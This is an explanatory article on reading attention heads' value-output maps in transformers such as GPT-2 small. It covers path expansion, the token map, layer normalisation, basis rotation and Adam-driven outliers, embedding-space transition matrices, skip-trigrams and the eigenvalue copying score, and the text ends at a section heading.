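# Reading an attention head's value-output map in token space and in the residual stream

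## What does an attention head's value-output map do?

An attention head carries information from one position in a text to another inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models. The head assigns a weight to the current position and to every earlier one, multiplies the vector at each of those positions by a matrix, and adds the weighted results at the current position. This matrix is the head's value-output map. It stays the same for every text once the model is trained, so a researcher can study it without running the model.

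*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) singled out this map for study. The paper belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps a person can follow, and later work on individual heads largely builds on its formulation. The map is hard to interpret because it turns one list of several hundred numbers into another, and neither list has an obvious meaning.

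### From text to logits

A language model works on tokens, the units into which a tokeniser cuts text. Its vocabulary is the list of all possible tokens. GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a model OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, according to the *GPT-2* documentation from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Many tokens are whole English words, but tokens and words don't correspond exactly. For example, the GPT-2 tokeniser gives "Hello" one number at the start of a text and a different number after a space, so the word takes up two places in the vocabulary.

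The model turns each token into a vector by looking up its column in the embedding matrix W_E. In GPT-2 small, each column has 768 numbers. GPT-2 also adds a vector that encodes the token's position. The result is the starting value of the residual stream, which has one vector of width d_model per position. Every layer adds its output to the stream, so the final vector is the sum of the embedding and all the layers' outputs. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses this sum to break a prediction into parts. Because layers can only add to the stream, a layer removes something by adding its negative.

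A single coordinate of the residual stream is no more inherently meaningful than any mixture of coordinates. If we rotated the whole space, and rotated every matrix that touches it to match, the model would behave the same way (normalisation, described below, complicates this a little).

GPT-2 small has 12 blocks, each made of an attention layer followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer. Each attention layer has 12 heads that work in parallel, and only these heads move information between positions. An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to 768 numbers. Because of the nonlinear step, a single matrix can't represent an MLP layer the way it can represent the value-output side of a head.

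Before each of these layers, and again at the end, the model applies layer normalisation. This subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight and adds a learned offset. Everything except the division is a fixed linear step plus a constant, and Elhage and colleagues merge that part into the neighbouring matrices. The remaining division scales the whole vector by one positive number at each position. Some newer models, such as Llama 2, don't subtract the mean.

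After the last block, the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row per token, turns the final vector into 50,257 scores called logits, one for each candidate next token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small on sentences that introduce two people, say Mary and John, and then break off after "John gave a drink to", so that the right continuation is "Mary". Over 100,000 examples, the logit of the right name was on average 3.56 higher than that of the other name. A gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

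*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) points out that GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so its W_U is W_E transposed. Other models train the two separately. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the rest of the design as the standard architecture of OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, but notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the architectures of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

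### What one head computes

Let x_j be the normalised residual-stream vector at position j. For each position i, an attention head first computes its attention weights. A matrix W_Q maps x_i to a query of 64 numbers, and a matrix W_K maps each x_j at or before position i to a key of the same length. The score for each j is the dot product of the query and that position's key, divided by the square root of 64. Softmax turns the scores into weights A[i,j], which are never negative and sum to one over j. The table of all these weights is the attention pattern.

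Separately, a matrix W_V compresses each x_j into a value vector W_V x_j, again of 64 numbers. This length is d_head. The head averages the value vectors using the attention weights, and an output matrix W_O expands the average back to 768 numbers. Everything after the attention weights is linear, so W_O can move inside the sum:

output at i = W_O Σ_j A[i,j] W_V x_j = Σ_j A[i,j] W_OV x_j, where W_OV = W_O W_V.

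Practical code never forms W_OV, the value-output map, because multiplying by two thin matrices takes much less computation than multiplying by one square one. The usual code also stacks the results of all the heads in a layer and applies a single large output matrix to the stack. Elhage and colleagues show that cutting this matrix into blocks, one per head, gives exactly the same sum, so one can treat the heads as independent contributors. The formula leaves out bias terms, the constants that GPT-2 adds at several points. This is harmless here because the attention weights sum to one, so the bias on the values contributes the same vector whatever the head attends to.

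In the Mary and John sentence, Wang and colleagues found a few "name mover heads" that act at the last word, "to", and place an average attention weight of 0.59 on the name that should come next. A name mover head with a weight of 0.59 on "Mary" adds 0.59 W_OV x_Mary to the stream at "to", plus terms with smaller weights for the other positions. If "Anna" replaces "Mary", the same W_OV acts on a different vector.

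In this formula, the queries and keys determine which positions the head reads from, and W_OV determines what the head does with what it reads. If two positions give the same weight to the same source, that source contributes the same vector to the head's output at both, whatever else differs between them. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this separation with a thought experiment in which a model is run once to record every attention pattern, then run again with the patterns fixed at the recorded values. If the model has only attention layers, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens (again setting normalisation aside).

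W_OV does not show which tokens the head attends to in practice, and a strong response to a token has no effect if the head never attends to it. The separation between where a head attends and what it writes also does not extend across layers. A vector that a head adds in layer 3 becomes part of the input to a head in layer 5, where it can change the queries and keys as well as the values. A value-output map may therefore matter mainly because it affects where later heads attend, even if its direct contribution to the logits is small.

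### The same map as a table of tokens

In GPT-2 small, W_OV has 768 × 768 = 589,824 entries, but the head has only 98,304 weights to produce them, 49,152 each in W_V and W_O. The rank of W_OV, which is the number of independent directions in its output, is at most 64 because everything passes through a value vector of 64 numbers. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) concludes that each head can read from and write to only a small subspace of the residual stream. The head cannot read at least 704 of the 768 dimensions at the source, meaning that a change to x_j along any of them leaves its value vector unchanged. It can write only within the span of the 64 columns of W_O.

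W_V and W_O are somewhat arbitrary on their own, which is a good reason to study their product. Multiplying W_V by any invertible 64 × 64 matrix and W_O by that matrix's inverse changes neither the product nor anything the model does.

To describe the product in terms of tokens, one multiplies it by the embedding matrix on the input side and the unembedding matrix on the output side:

C = W_U W_OV W_E.

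This is the token map, whose entry C[t,s] is the head's direct contribution to the logit of token t per unit of attention to token s. This assumes that the head receives the bare embedding of s and that its output goes straight to the logits. If C[Mary, Mary] were 10, for example, an attention weight of 0.59 would add 5.9 to the logit of "Mary" before the final normalisation rescales it. A head that raises the logit of whatever token it attends to is called a copying head.

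The token map for one GPT-2 small head has 50,257 × 50,257 entries, about 2.5 billion, or some 25,700 for every weight in the head's W_V and W_O. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) gives Llama 3.1's vocabulary as roughly 130,000 tokens, so the token map for one of its heads would have about 17 billion entries. In GPT-2 small, the map's rank is still at most 64, because multiplying by W_E and W_U cannot create new independent directions. Its entries therefore cannot all vary independently. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, each with its own token map, and these maps differ only because of W_OV, since all of them use the same W_E and W_U.

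| Symbol | Shape | Size in GPT-2 small | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| W_E | d_model × vocabulary | 768 × 50,257 | token to vector |
| W_V | d_head × d_model | 64 × 768 | source vector to value vector |
| W_O | d_model × d_head | 768 × 64 | averaged values to head output |
| W_OV | d_model × d_model | 768 × 768, rank at most 64 | source vector to head output |
| W_U | vocabulary × d_model | 50,257 × 768 | final vector to logits |
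| C | vocabulary × vocabulary | 50,257 × 50,257, rank at most 64 | attended token to logits |

These shapes assume that vectors are columns and that matrices act from the left. The column of C for token s lists the head's effect on each logit when it attends to s. Elhage and colleagues use this convention, as does *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025). Others write vectors as rows, which reverses the order of every product. Elhelo and Geva call the value-output map W_VO and the token map M = E W_VO U, whose rows correspond to source tokens. Ferrando and colleagues write the token map as W_E W_OV W_U and call it the full OV circuit. Both versions are the transpose of C. Transposing a matrix swaps its rows and columns but doesn't change its eigenvalues or singular values, so numerical results about these carry over between papers.

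### Eigenvalues, singular values and the logit lens

An eigenvector of a square matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. A positive eigenvalue of a value-output map marks a direction that the head passes on with its sign intact, and a negative one marks a direction that it reverses. (Eigenvalues can also be complex numbers, in which case the map rotates as well as stretches.)

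The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes W_OV as a sum of at most 64 terms, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength. The two directions in a term can differ. For each term, the head multiplies the component of x_j along the input direction by the strength and writes the result along the output direction. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) uses the SVD this way to interpret the heads of CLIP, a model of images and text. The paper uses row vectors, so its left singular vectors are the input directions and its right singular vectors are the output directions. With column vectors, these roles are swapped.

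The logit lens applies the unembedding to a residual-stream vector from before the last layer and treats the result as scores over tokens. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) extends this method, under the name vocabulary projection, to the outputs of single heads, but warns that it may be less accurate there than on the residual stream. The factor W_U in the token map applies this projection to everything the head can write.

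With these tools a researcher can describe a head by its input and output tokens, or by the directions it reads and writes. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) combines the two: it compares heads as subspaces of the residual stream, then labels each subspace with the tokens whose unembedding vectors lie most nearly within it. But the two descriptions rest on different assumptions, as the name mover heads show. The earliest of these heads are in the tenth of GPT-2 small's twelve blocks, so the vector x_Mary that reaches them is the embedding of "Mary" plus whatever the first nine blocks have added. The token map uses the embedding alone and counts only the direct effect on the logits, but its entries are easy to read. Analyzing W_OV itself avoids both simplifications, but it gives the researcher up to 64 pairs of unlabelled directions.

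## Why does multiplying by the embedding and unembedding matrices give a map between tokens?

The value-output map acts between vectors of the residual stream. In a model with one attention layer and no MLP layers, multiplying it by W_E and W_U gives a map between tokens that the model actually computes, because this map appears in the formula for the logits. Elhage and colleagues derived it from that formula, mostly for small models whose layers have 12 heads of width 64.

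### Multiplying out a one-layer model

Leave biases, normalisation and position aside for the moment. Let e(s) be the vector with a 1 in the place of token s and 0 everywhere else, so that W_E e(s) is the embedding of s. For a text with tokens s_1 to s_n, the model first embeds each token:

x_j = W_E e(s_j)

The attention layer then adds the output of every head h to the stream:

y_i = x_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h[i,j] W_OV^h x_j

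Finally, the unembedding turns the result into logits:

logits at i = W_U y_i

Substituting the first two lines into the third gives

logits at i = W_U W_E e(s_i) + Σ_h Σ_j A^h[i,j] (W_U W_OV^h W_E) e(s_j).

The matrix in brackets is the token map C of head h, and multiplying it by e(s_j) picks out the column for token s_j. The substitution uses nothing except the rule that a matrix times a sum is the sum of the products, so it involves no approximation. Elhage and colleagues call it path expansion, because each term in the result follows one route from an input token to the logits. They write the whole model as

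T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_E),

where the factor to the left of ⊗ mixes positions, the factor to the right acts on the vector at each position, and Id is the identity matrix, which leaves every position where it is.

Suppose the text is "Mary gave" and a head at "gave" puts a weight of 0.8 on "Mary" and 0.2 on "gave". The head then adds 0.8 C[t,Mary] + 0.2 C[t,gave] to the logit of each token t. With 12 heads, the logits at "gave" are the sum of 12 such contributions and W_U W_E e(gave).

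That last term involves no attention, so it can only use the current token to predict the next one. A model with no layers consists only of this term, and the best it can do is approximate how often each token follows each other token in the training text. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Barack", which "Obama" often follows. They conclude that one shouldn't expect W_U to be the inverse of W_E, despite its name. A head that passed an embedding on unchanged would have the token map W_U W_E, which in their models is closer to a table of likely next tokens than to a map from each token to itself. The input and output sides of C use the same list of tokens, but a token's embedding and its unembedding can be quite different vectors.

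Each head's term is exact, but it isn't always meaningful on its own. If two heads had identical attention patterns, the logits would depend only on the sum of their token maps, and training could split that sum between them in any way. Elhage and colleagues note that a head may have a weight of zero for some token because another head already attends to that token and has the same effect.

### What depends on the text

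Researchers often describe the token map as input-independent. This is true of C itself but not of the attention weights that multiply it. Elhage and colleagues write the attention pattern of a first-layer head as

A = softmax(tᵀ W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E t), where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

and t is the matrix whose columns are the vectors e(s_1) to e(s_n). The tokens therefore enter the model twice, once through C and once through A, and the softmax makes A a nonlinear function of them.

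The thought experiment freezes the attention patterns, which removes the second dependence. If "Anna" replaces "Mary" in the example and the weights stay at 0.8 and 0.2, the logit of t changes by exactly 0.8 (C[t,Anna] − C[t,Mary]). In the real model, the new name also has a new key, so the weight on the first position might fall to 0.5. The weight on "gave" would then rise to 0.5, because the weights sum to one. A researcher can't predict that part of the change from C alone and would need to use W_QK or run the model.

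The models that Elhage and colleagues studied add position vectors only when computing queries and keys, so W_V never acts on a position vector and the derivation holds unchanged. GPT-2 adds a position vector to the residual stream, so its heads can also move information about position. The expansion then gains a term W_U W_OV W_P for each head, where W_P contains the position vectors. This term maps positions to output tokens and is not included in C.

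### Biases and layer normalisation

Everything in layer normalisation except the division can merge into the neighbouring matrices. TransformerLens, a software library for studying the internals of transformers, rewrites the weights in this way when it loads a model, and the documentation in *Further Comments* sets out the algebra. In symbols, layer normalisation turns a stream vector x into

g ⊙ (M x / σ) + b.

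Here M subtracts the mean from every coordinate, σ is the standard deviation of the coordinates, ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and g and b are the learned gain and offset. M is a fixed matrix, and multiplying by g is the same as applying a diagonal matrix G. A head that applies W_OV to the normalised vector therefore computes W_OV G M x / σ plus the constant W_OV b. Replacing W_OV by W_OV G M and W_U by W_U G' M, where G' holds the gain of the final normalisation, leaves the model's output unchanged.

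The constant W_OV b is harmless for the same reason the value bias is. TransformerLens moves the value biases of all the heads into a single bias for the whole layer.

The division by σ can't move into the weights, because σ depends on the text. If C now stands for the token map computed from the rewritten matrices, a source position j that holds token s contributes

A[i,j] C[t,s] / (σ_j τ_i)

to the logit of t at position i, where σ_j is the standard deviation of the source vector and τ_i is the standard deviation of the final vector at i. Dividing by σ_j scales a whole column of C by the same factor, so the order of the tokens within a column is safe. Comparisons between columns are less safe. An entry of 10 in the column for "Mary" may have a smaller effect than an entry of 8 in the column for "Anna" if the vector at "Mary" is longer.

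In a one-layer model without position vectors in the stream, σ_j depends only on the token, so one can normalise every column of W_E in advance, as Elhage and colleagues did for their one-layer models. In a deep model, σ_j also depends on everything that earlier layers have written at position j. The final scale τ_i widens or narrows the gaps between all the logits at one position by the same factor, without changing their order. A large vector written by any layer can change τ_i in a way that shrinks a head's effect on the probabilities, even though the head's own output stays the same. *Further Comments* recommends treating these scales as constants for most purposes, but considering them when the components under study make up a large part of the stream vector's length.

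Another option is to remove LayerNorm from the model by fine-tuning. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* reports that this works for GPT-2 small, and *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Khara and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to GPT-2 XL, the largest model in the family. Without LayerNorm, the expansion has no variable scales. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so strictly speaking, the resulting token maps describe the fine-tuned model, not the original.

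Softmax probabilities depend only on differences between logits, so adding the same number to every entry in a column of C doesn't change the model's predictions. That number is another arbitrary choice, which TransformerLens fixes by shifting W_U so that the logits always average zero. Each entry of C then measures how much the head raises a token's logit relative to the average token's.

### Why tokens and not coordinates?

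Path expansion shows that C is part of the computation, but this doesn't explain why a researcher should prefer C to W_OV, which is also part of the computation and much smaller. The usual reason is that the coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary, unlike the tokens.

Take any invertible d_model × d_model matrix R and make three replacements in every head:

W_E → R W_E, W_OV → R W_OV R⁻¹, W_U → W_U R⁻¹.

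After also adjusting the matrices that compute queries and keys, each stream vector x becomes R x, and the attention weights and logits stay the same. No experiment on the model's behaviour could distinguish the two versions. But the entries of W_OV have changed, and those of C haven't:

(W_U R⁻¹)(R W_OV R⁻¹)(R W_E) = W_U W_OV W_E.

A model with two tokens and two dimensions makes the difference visible. Let the embedding of "cat" be (1, 0) and that of "dog" be (0, 1), let W_U be the identity, and let the head double the first coordinate and discard the second. Rotating the stream by 45 degrees gives

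| | Before the rotation | After the rotation |
|---|---|---|
| W_OV, first row | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |
| W_OV, second row | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| C, row for "cat" | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| C, row for "dog" | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Someone reading the entries of W_OV would conclude that the head uses one coordinate in the first version and both equally in the second, but from C they would conclude that it copies "cat" and ignores "dog" in both versions.

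Elhage and colleagues describe this by saying that the residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning that nothing in the architecture makes meaningful directions more likely to align with single coordinates. Normalisation narrows the argument slightly because it divides by the standard deviation, which depends on a vector's length. Once the gain and centring are folded into the weights, R therefore has to preserve length, so it must be a rotation or a reflection.

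Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested this on a language model with 200 million parameters, using a form of normalisation that treats all directions alike. They multiplied every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream by a random rotation or its inverse, then measured the loss, which is the model's average prediction error. The loss was about 3.02 before the rotation, and rotating changed it much less than retraining from a different random start would. The argument therefore holds in practice, even with the rounding errors of real hardware.

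The argument counts against reading W_OV entry by entry, but not against descriptions that a rotation leaves unchanged. These include whether one head writes along the direction that another head reads, and some numerical summaries of W_OV. Tokens also aren't the only labels available. Elhage and colleagues list the activations of MLP neurons among the quantities that have a privileged basis, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Multiplying W_OV W_E by an MLP layer's input matrix, instead of W_U, gives a table of how strongly the head excites each neuron when it attends to each token. Tokens have the advantage that people already know what they are, whereas someone has to work out what a neuron responds to.

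### Coordinates in trained models

Trained models seem to favour particular coordinates of the residual stream, although nothing in the architecture does. Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, had found that a few coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah saw the same thing in their smaller model. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates produced outliers, which they defined as values above 6 in absolute size. If the model's feature directions were random, a large feature would be spread thinly over all the coordinates.

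They also measured kurtosis, which needs no threshold. Kurtosis describes how heavy the tails of a distribution are, and it equals 3 for a normal distribution. The coordinates of a random direction in a high-dimensional space behave like draws from a normal distribution, so a stream with no preferred coordinates should have a kurtosis of about 3. The kurtosis they measured was far higher, and it fell to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the same vectors.

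The researchers looked for the cause of the outliers by ruling out candidates. The outliers remained when they replaced layer normalisation with a version that treats all directions alike. They then trained a model with a fixed rotation between the stream and its layers. It performed as well as the original, and the outliers appeared in the coordinates that the layers used for their own calculations but not in those of the stream. This made rounding errors an unlikely explanation. The remaining candidate was Adam, the standard algorithm for training transformers, and they provisionally concluded that it was the cause. Adam scales the update to each weight by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient, so it distinguishes the coordinates in which the weights are stored from other directions.

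Caples and Neuhaus later tested Adam directly in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*. They trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which has no such scaling. With Adam, the kurtosis rose to more than 100 above that of a normal distribution, while with SGD it stayed at about the normal distribution's value. SGD needed roughly 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, which explains why few people train language models with it.

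Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, found a similar pattern in GPT-2 models, with a kurtosis of 140 for Adam and about 3 for SGD. Their SGD model also predicted text less well, so weaker training could explain some or all of the difference. They therefore built a variant of Adam that rotates the gradients before it computes its running estimates. The outliers disappeared, with no loss of performance. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) reports that outliers also shrink when a constant in Adam's formula is increased, which weakens the scaling of individual weights. These results are strong evidence that Adam produces outliers, although exactly how it does so is still unclear.

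C is the same in every coordinate system, so this alignment doesn't change it. But a researcher who reads the raw entries of W_OV may find striking rows and columns that reflect the training algorithm more than anything the head does with language. Kaul and colleagues suspect the same of the outlier coordinates, which are the same for every input.

The equivalence between rotated models also applies only to finished models. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained transformers that started as exactly the same function and differed only by a rotation inside each head's query and key matrices. Adam separated them at the first step, and by the end of training the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56 per cent of their size. Plain gradient descent kept the models together. Singh's rotations act inside a head and not on the residual stream, but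 they show that a choice of coordinates can influence which model Adam produces even when it doesn't change the initial function.

### Hidden states as vectors over the vocabulary

In a deep model, path expansion still produces the term A ⊗ C for each head, because the original embedding remains part of the vector that the head receives. But this term describes only one path among many, and because of the MLP layers, not all the other paths can be expanded into products of matrices.

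Dar, Geva and colleagues proposed a broader justification in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*. They argue that if the logit lens's token scores meaningfully describe any hidden state (a residual-stream vector at any layer), then token scores should also be enough to describe what a head does.

They write hidden states as rows and use a single embedding matrix E, of size d_model × vocabulary, so the scores for a hidden state x are x E. A right inverse of E is a matrix E' for which E E' = I, the identity matrix. One exists as long as the 768 rows of GPT-2 small's embedding matrix are independent. Inserting E E' changes nothing, so the scores of the head's output, per unit of attention, are

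x W_VO E = x E E' W_VO E = (x E)(E' W_VO E).

The matrix E' W_VO E maps vocabulary scores to vocabulary scores, and Dar and colleagues call it a transition matrix. This holds for every hidden state x at every layer, and multiplying x by E loses no information because one can always recover x from x E.

However, the individual entries of the transition matrix depend on which right inverse of E one uses to insert the identity, and E has infinitely many. In GPT-2 small, the scores x E are a list of 50,257 numbers computed from a hidden state x of only 768, so most lists of scores don't correspond to any hidden state. All right inverses give the same result for lists that come from a hidden state, but they give different results for other lists. The row for "Mary" is the output for the list with a 1 for "Mary" and 0 for every other token, which generally doesn't come from a hidden state.

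The standard choice of inverse for E would be the pseudo-inverse, Eᵀ(E Eᵀ)⁻¹. Dar and colleagues used the transpose Eᵀ, which is a true inverse only if E Eᵀ is the identity. They chose it because no one can study 50,257 scores, so in practice a researcher keeps only the k highest, and the inverse needs to work well when the rest are dropped.

To compare the transpose with the pseudo-inverse, they drew 300 random vectors and took them in pairs. They converted one vector of each pair with E and the other with the candidate inverse, then kept the 1,000 largest entries of each result. They checked how well the product of these shortened lists matched the product of the original vectors. The transpose scored 0.83 on average and the pseudo-inverse 0.10.

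The transpose's advantage over the pseudo-inverse depends on the length of the list and on the model. In GPT-2 medium, the transpose was better for lists of 10 to 500 tokens, though the two did about equally well on real hidden states. The pseudo-inverse did better for much longer lists. In GPT-2 large, the pseudo-inverse scored erratically but was ahead at most lengths, and Dar and colleagues still preferred the transpose because it was more predictable. The transpose is therefore a compromise made to get short, readable lists, and it approximates an inverse well only in that setting.

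With the transpose, the transition matrix becomes Eᵀ W_VO E. For GPT-2, whose W_U is W_E transposed, this is the token map C in row-vector form. Both derivations therefore give the same map, but they use W_E for different reasons. Path expansion includes it because tokens enter the model through it, while Dar and colleagues' derivation uses it in place of an inverse of the unembedding. If the embedding and unembedding matrices are trained separately, substituting the transpose gives W_U W_OV W_Uᵀ in column notation, whereas path expansion still gives W_U W_OV W_E. Dar and colleagues also offer a more intuitive account, in which one feeds a head each token's embedding and uses inner products to see which tokens the output resembles. Like path expansion, this account uses the input embedding on the input side.

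The derivations also support different claims. Path expansion gives the exact contribution of one path, up to the scales from normalisation, and requires no assumption about what hidden states mean. Dar and colleagues' transition matrix is meant to apply to whatever a head receives, but it is informative only if scores over tokens describe hidden states well. The algebra can't establish this, because hidden states can be rewritten in terms of any large enough set of vectors, including random ones. Dar and colleagues support the assumption with experiments on trained models, and they acknowledge that factors outside the vocabulary may also matter. Their derivation also needs a linear unembedding, which GPT-2 has, but BERT applies a small nonlinear network first.

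Elhage and colleagues report that in models with a wide residual stream, the embeddings and unembeddings were concentrated in a fairly small share of the dimensions. Layers can use the remaining dimensions, which make up most of the stream, to pass other information to each other. A vector in those dimensions hardly changes the token scores, even if a later layer depends on it, which is a reason to be cautious about the assumption.

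## How is the token map read, and how is copying measured?

A head's token map has billions of entries, too many to read in full. Researchers either look at selected entries or reduce the whole map to a single number. Most of these numbers measure copying, which is easy to define because the map's rows and columns list the same tokens.

### Columns, blocks, top entries and the diagonal

The simplest approach is to sort the column for a source token, such as "Mary". If the top tokens are "Mary" with and without a leading space, the head seems to copy. If they are "she" and "her", the head seems to pass on information about gender. *Copy Suppression* (2023), a study of one head in GPT-2 small, reads columns this way, but uses the effective embedding (a token's vector after the first MLP layer) instead of the raw embedding. Sorting a row shows which source tokens raise a particular output most.

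A researcher learns little about the head in general from one column, because it covers only one token. Searching the whole map for its largest entries finds the strongest pairs of tokens without the researcher having to know in advance what to look for. But the 1,000 largest make up only one in every 2.5 million entries, and they may not be typical.

A researcher who already has a hypothesis can examine only the block of the map for the relevant tokens, though this gives no information about the tokens left out. For 100 first names, the block has 10,000 entries, and comparing its diagonal with the rest shows whether the head copies names or just raises the logits of all names together. A block with countries as columns and capitals as rows tests whether the head maps countries to their capitals (Elhelo and Geva's method scores heads on whole lists of such pairs).

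Each diagonal entry of the full map, C[s,s], is the amount by which attending to token s raises the logit of s. Most measures of copying use the diagonal, directly or indirectly.

### Centring and vector length

Raw entries can mislead in two ways. First, a column may contain a constant shared by all its entries, which has no effect after softmax. Suppose a head's column for "Mary" has 12 in the row for "Mary", 11 in the row for "John", and an average of 10. In another head, the corresponding values are 3, −1 and 0. The first head has the larger diagonal entry, but most of it has no effect on the prediction. After subtracting each column's average, the entries for "Mary" are 2 and 3, so the second head does more to promote "Mary" over the average token. This subtraction is called centring, and TransformerLens builds it into W_U. The average includes thousands of tokens that hardly ever occur,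 so for comparing two names, the difference between their entries is a better guide than either centred value.

The second problem is the length of the vectors. If e_s is the embedding of s and u_t is the row of W_U for t, then

C[t,s] = u_t · W_OV e_s = |u_t| × |W_OV e_s| × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between u_t and what the head writes. Doubling the length of e_s doubles the whole column for s, so a map computed from raw embeddings exaggerates tokens with long ones unless one normalises the columns of W_E first.

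A long u_t makes every entry in the row for t larger in magnitude, whether positive or negative. The model's logits do depend on this length, but it is the same for every head, so it doesn't distinguish one head from another. A list of the largest entries can repeat the same few output tokens because their vectors are long. Dividing each row by |u_t| removes the effect of length, but the entries then depend only on the direction of u_t and no longer give the change in the logit.

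Differences in vector length can outweigh everything else that determines which tokens rank highest. In a forum comment, Aryaman Arora described applying the unembedding directly to token embeddings, without passing them through a head. In GPT-2, the top output was almost always the input token. In GPT-Neo, an open model family from the research group EleutherAI, it was always the token with the longest vector. The check was informal, but it suggests that a method that gives sensible lists in GPT-2 may need rescaling in other models.

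### Skip-trigrams in one-layer models

Elhage and colleagues read C together with a second token table, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E, which gives the attention score between a destination token (the one the head attends from) and a source token. For a given source, they listed the destination tokens with the highest attention scores and the output tokens with the highest entries in C. Each combination of source, destination and output is a skip-trigram, a pattern of three tokens with a gap after the first. In "keep … in mind", the source is "keep", the destination is "in", and the head raises the logit of "mind".

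Copying was by far the most common pattern in the one-layer models studied. A head raised the probability of the token it attended to and, to a lesser extent, of similar tokens. It also tended to attend back to a token only from places where that token could plausibly come next. For example, when "lambda" had appeared earlier in a text, one head raised the probability of "lambda" after a backslash, since the typesetting language LaTeX writes the Greek letter as "\lambda".

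Some of the patterns only make sense once you know how the tokeniser splits words. " Ralph" with a leading space is one token, but "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph splits into "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and raise "alph". This completes a copy of the name, but the entry lies off the diagonal of C because the source and output tokens differ. Other skip-trigrams store facts. For example, attending from "K" to "Israel" raises "nes", the next piece of "Knesset", Israel's parliament.

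Elhage and colleagues chose these examples because they were interesting, but they also published unselected lists of the largest entries. A skip-trigram describes only a possible effect. If the text contains another token that the head scores much higher than "keep", the attention weight on "keep" falls towards zero and "mind" gets almost no boost. The scores for different destination tokens aren't directly comparable, and the researchers found no clearly right way to normalise them. So even a full list of skip-trigrams wouldn't be enough to predict what a one-layer model does with a given text.

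### "Keep in bay"

The two tables also explain a kind of mistake that would look baffling from the outside. A head's contribution to an output is an attention weight, which depends on the source and destination, multiplied by an entry of C, which depends on the source and output. No term depends on all three tokens at once. Suppose a head has learned both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". It puts a weight of 0.5 on "keep" from "in" and 0.4 from "at", and its column for "keep" has 6 for "mind" and 5 for "bay". These invented numbers give the following boosts:

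| | "mind" | "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| After "keep … in" | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| After "keep … at" | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The head can't boost the correct phrases "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" without also boosting the incorrect phrases "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". In this example, it boosts "keep in bay" more than "keep at bay".

The rest of the model can partly correct these errors. The term W_U W_E can lower the logit for "mind" after every "at", and a second head could handle one of the phrases. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in their models' weights, and thought the head probably still helped on balance. They didn't measure how much the errors reduced prediction accuracy or whether they persist in larger models.

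### The copying score

Elhage and colleagues summarized the whole map by its eigenvalues so that they could count copying heads automatically. If C v = λ v and λ is a positive real number, then v is a weighted combination of tokens that raises the logits of that same combination. An eigenvector usually has both positive and negative entries. For example, if its entries are positive for plural nouns and negative for singular ones, then plurals raise the logits of plurals and lower those of singulars, and singulars do the reverse.

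The copying score is

Σ λ_i / Σ |λ_i|,

the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values. It is 1 if all the non-zero eigenvalues are positive and −1 if they are all negative. Complex eigenvalues of a real matrix come in pairs whose imaginary parts cancel in the numerator, so the score is always real, but their full size counts in the denominator. A map that mostly rotates vectors therefore scores close to zero. One can get the eigenvalues from a 64 × 64 matrix, as TransformerLens' *FactoredMatrix* does, because swapping the order of two factors leaves the non-zero eigenvalues unchanged.

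In a random matrix, positive and negative eigenvalues should balance, and Elhage and colleagues saw roughly this in their models before training. After training, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model had clearly positive scores. This matched what the researchers saw when they inspected the entries by hand.

The score weights each eigenvalue by its size, so it is not simply the share of eigenvalues that are positive, as people sometimes describe it. If one eigenvalue is 100 and the other 63 are −1, the score is 37/163, or about 0.23, although only one eigenvalue in 64 is positive. The score also doesn't depend on the head's overall strength. Dividing W_OV by a thousand leaves the score unchanged, so a head with a score of 1 may have no noticeable effect on the model.

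A head can score high without copying individual tokens. In somewhat larger models, Elhage and colleagues often found heads that pass on a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose pronouns and verb forms. They thought this was a meaningful kind of copying, which is one reason they didn't settle on a strict definition.

### Why positive eigenvalues don't prove copying

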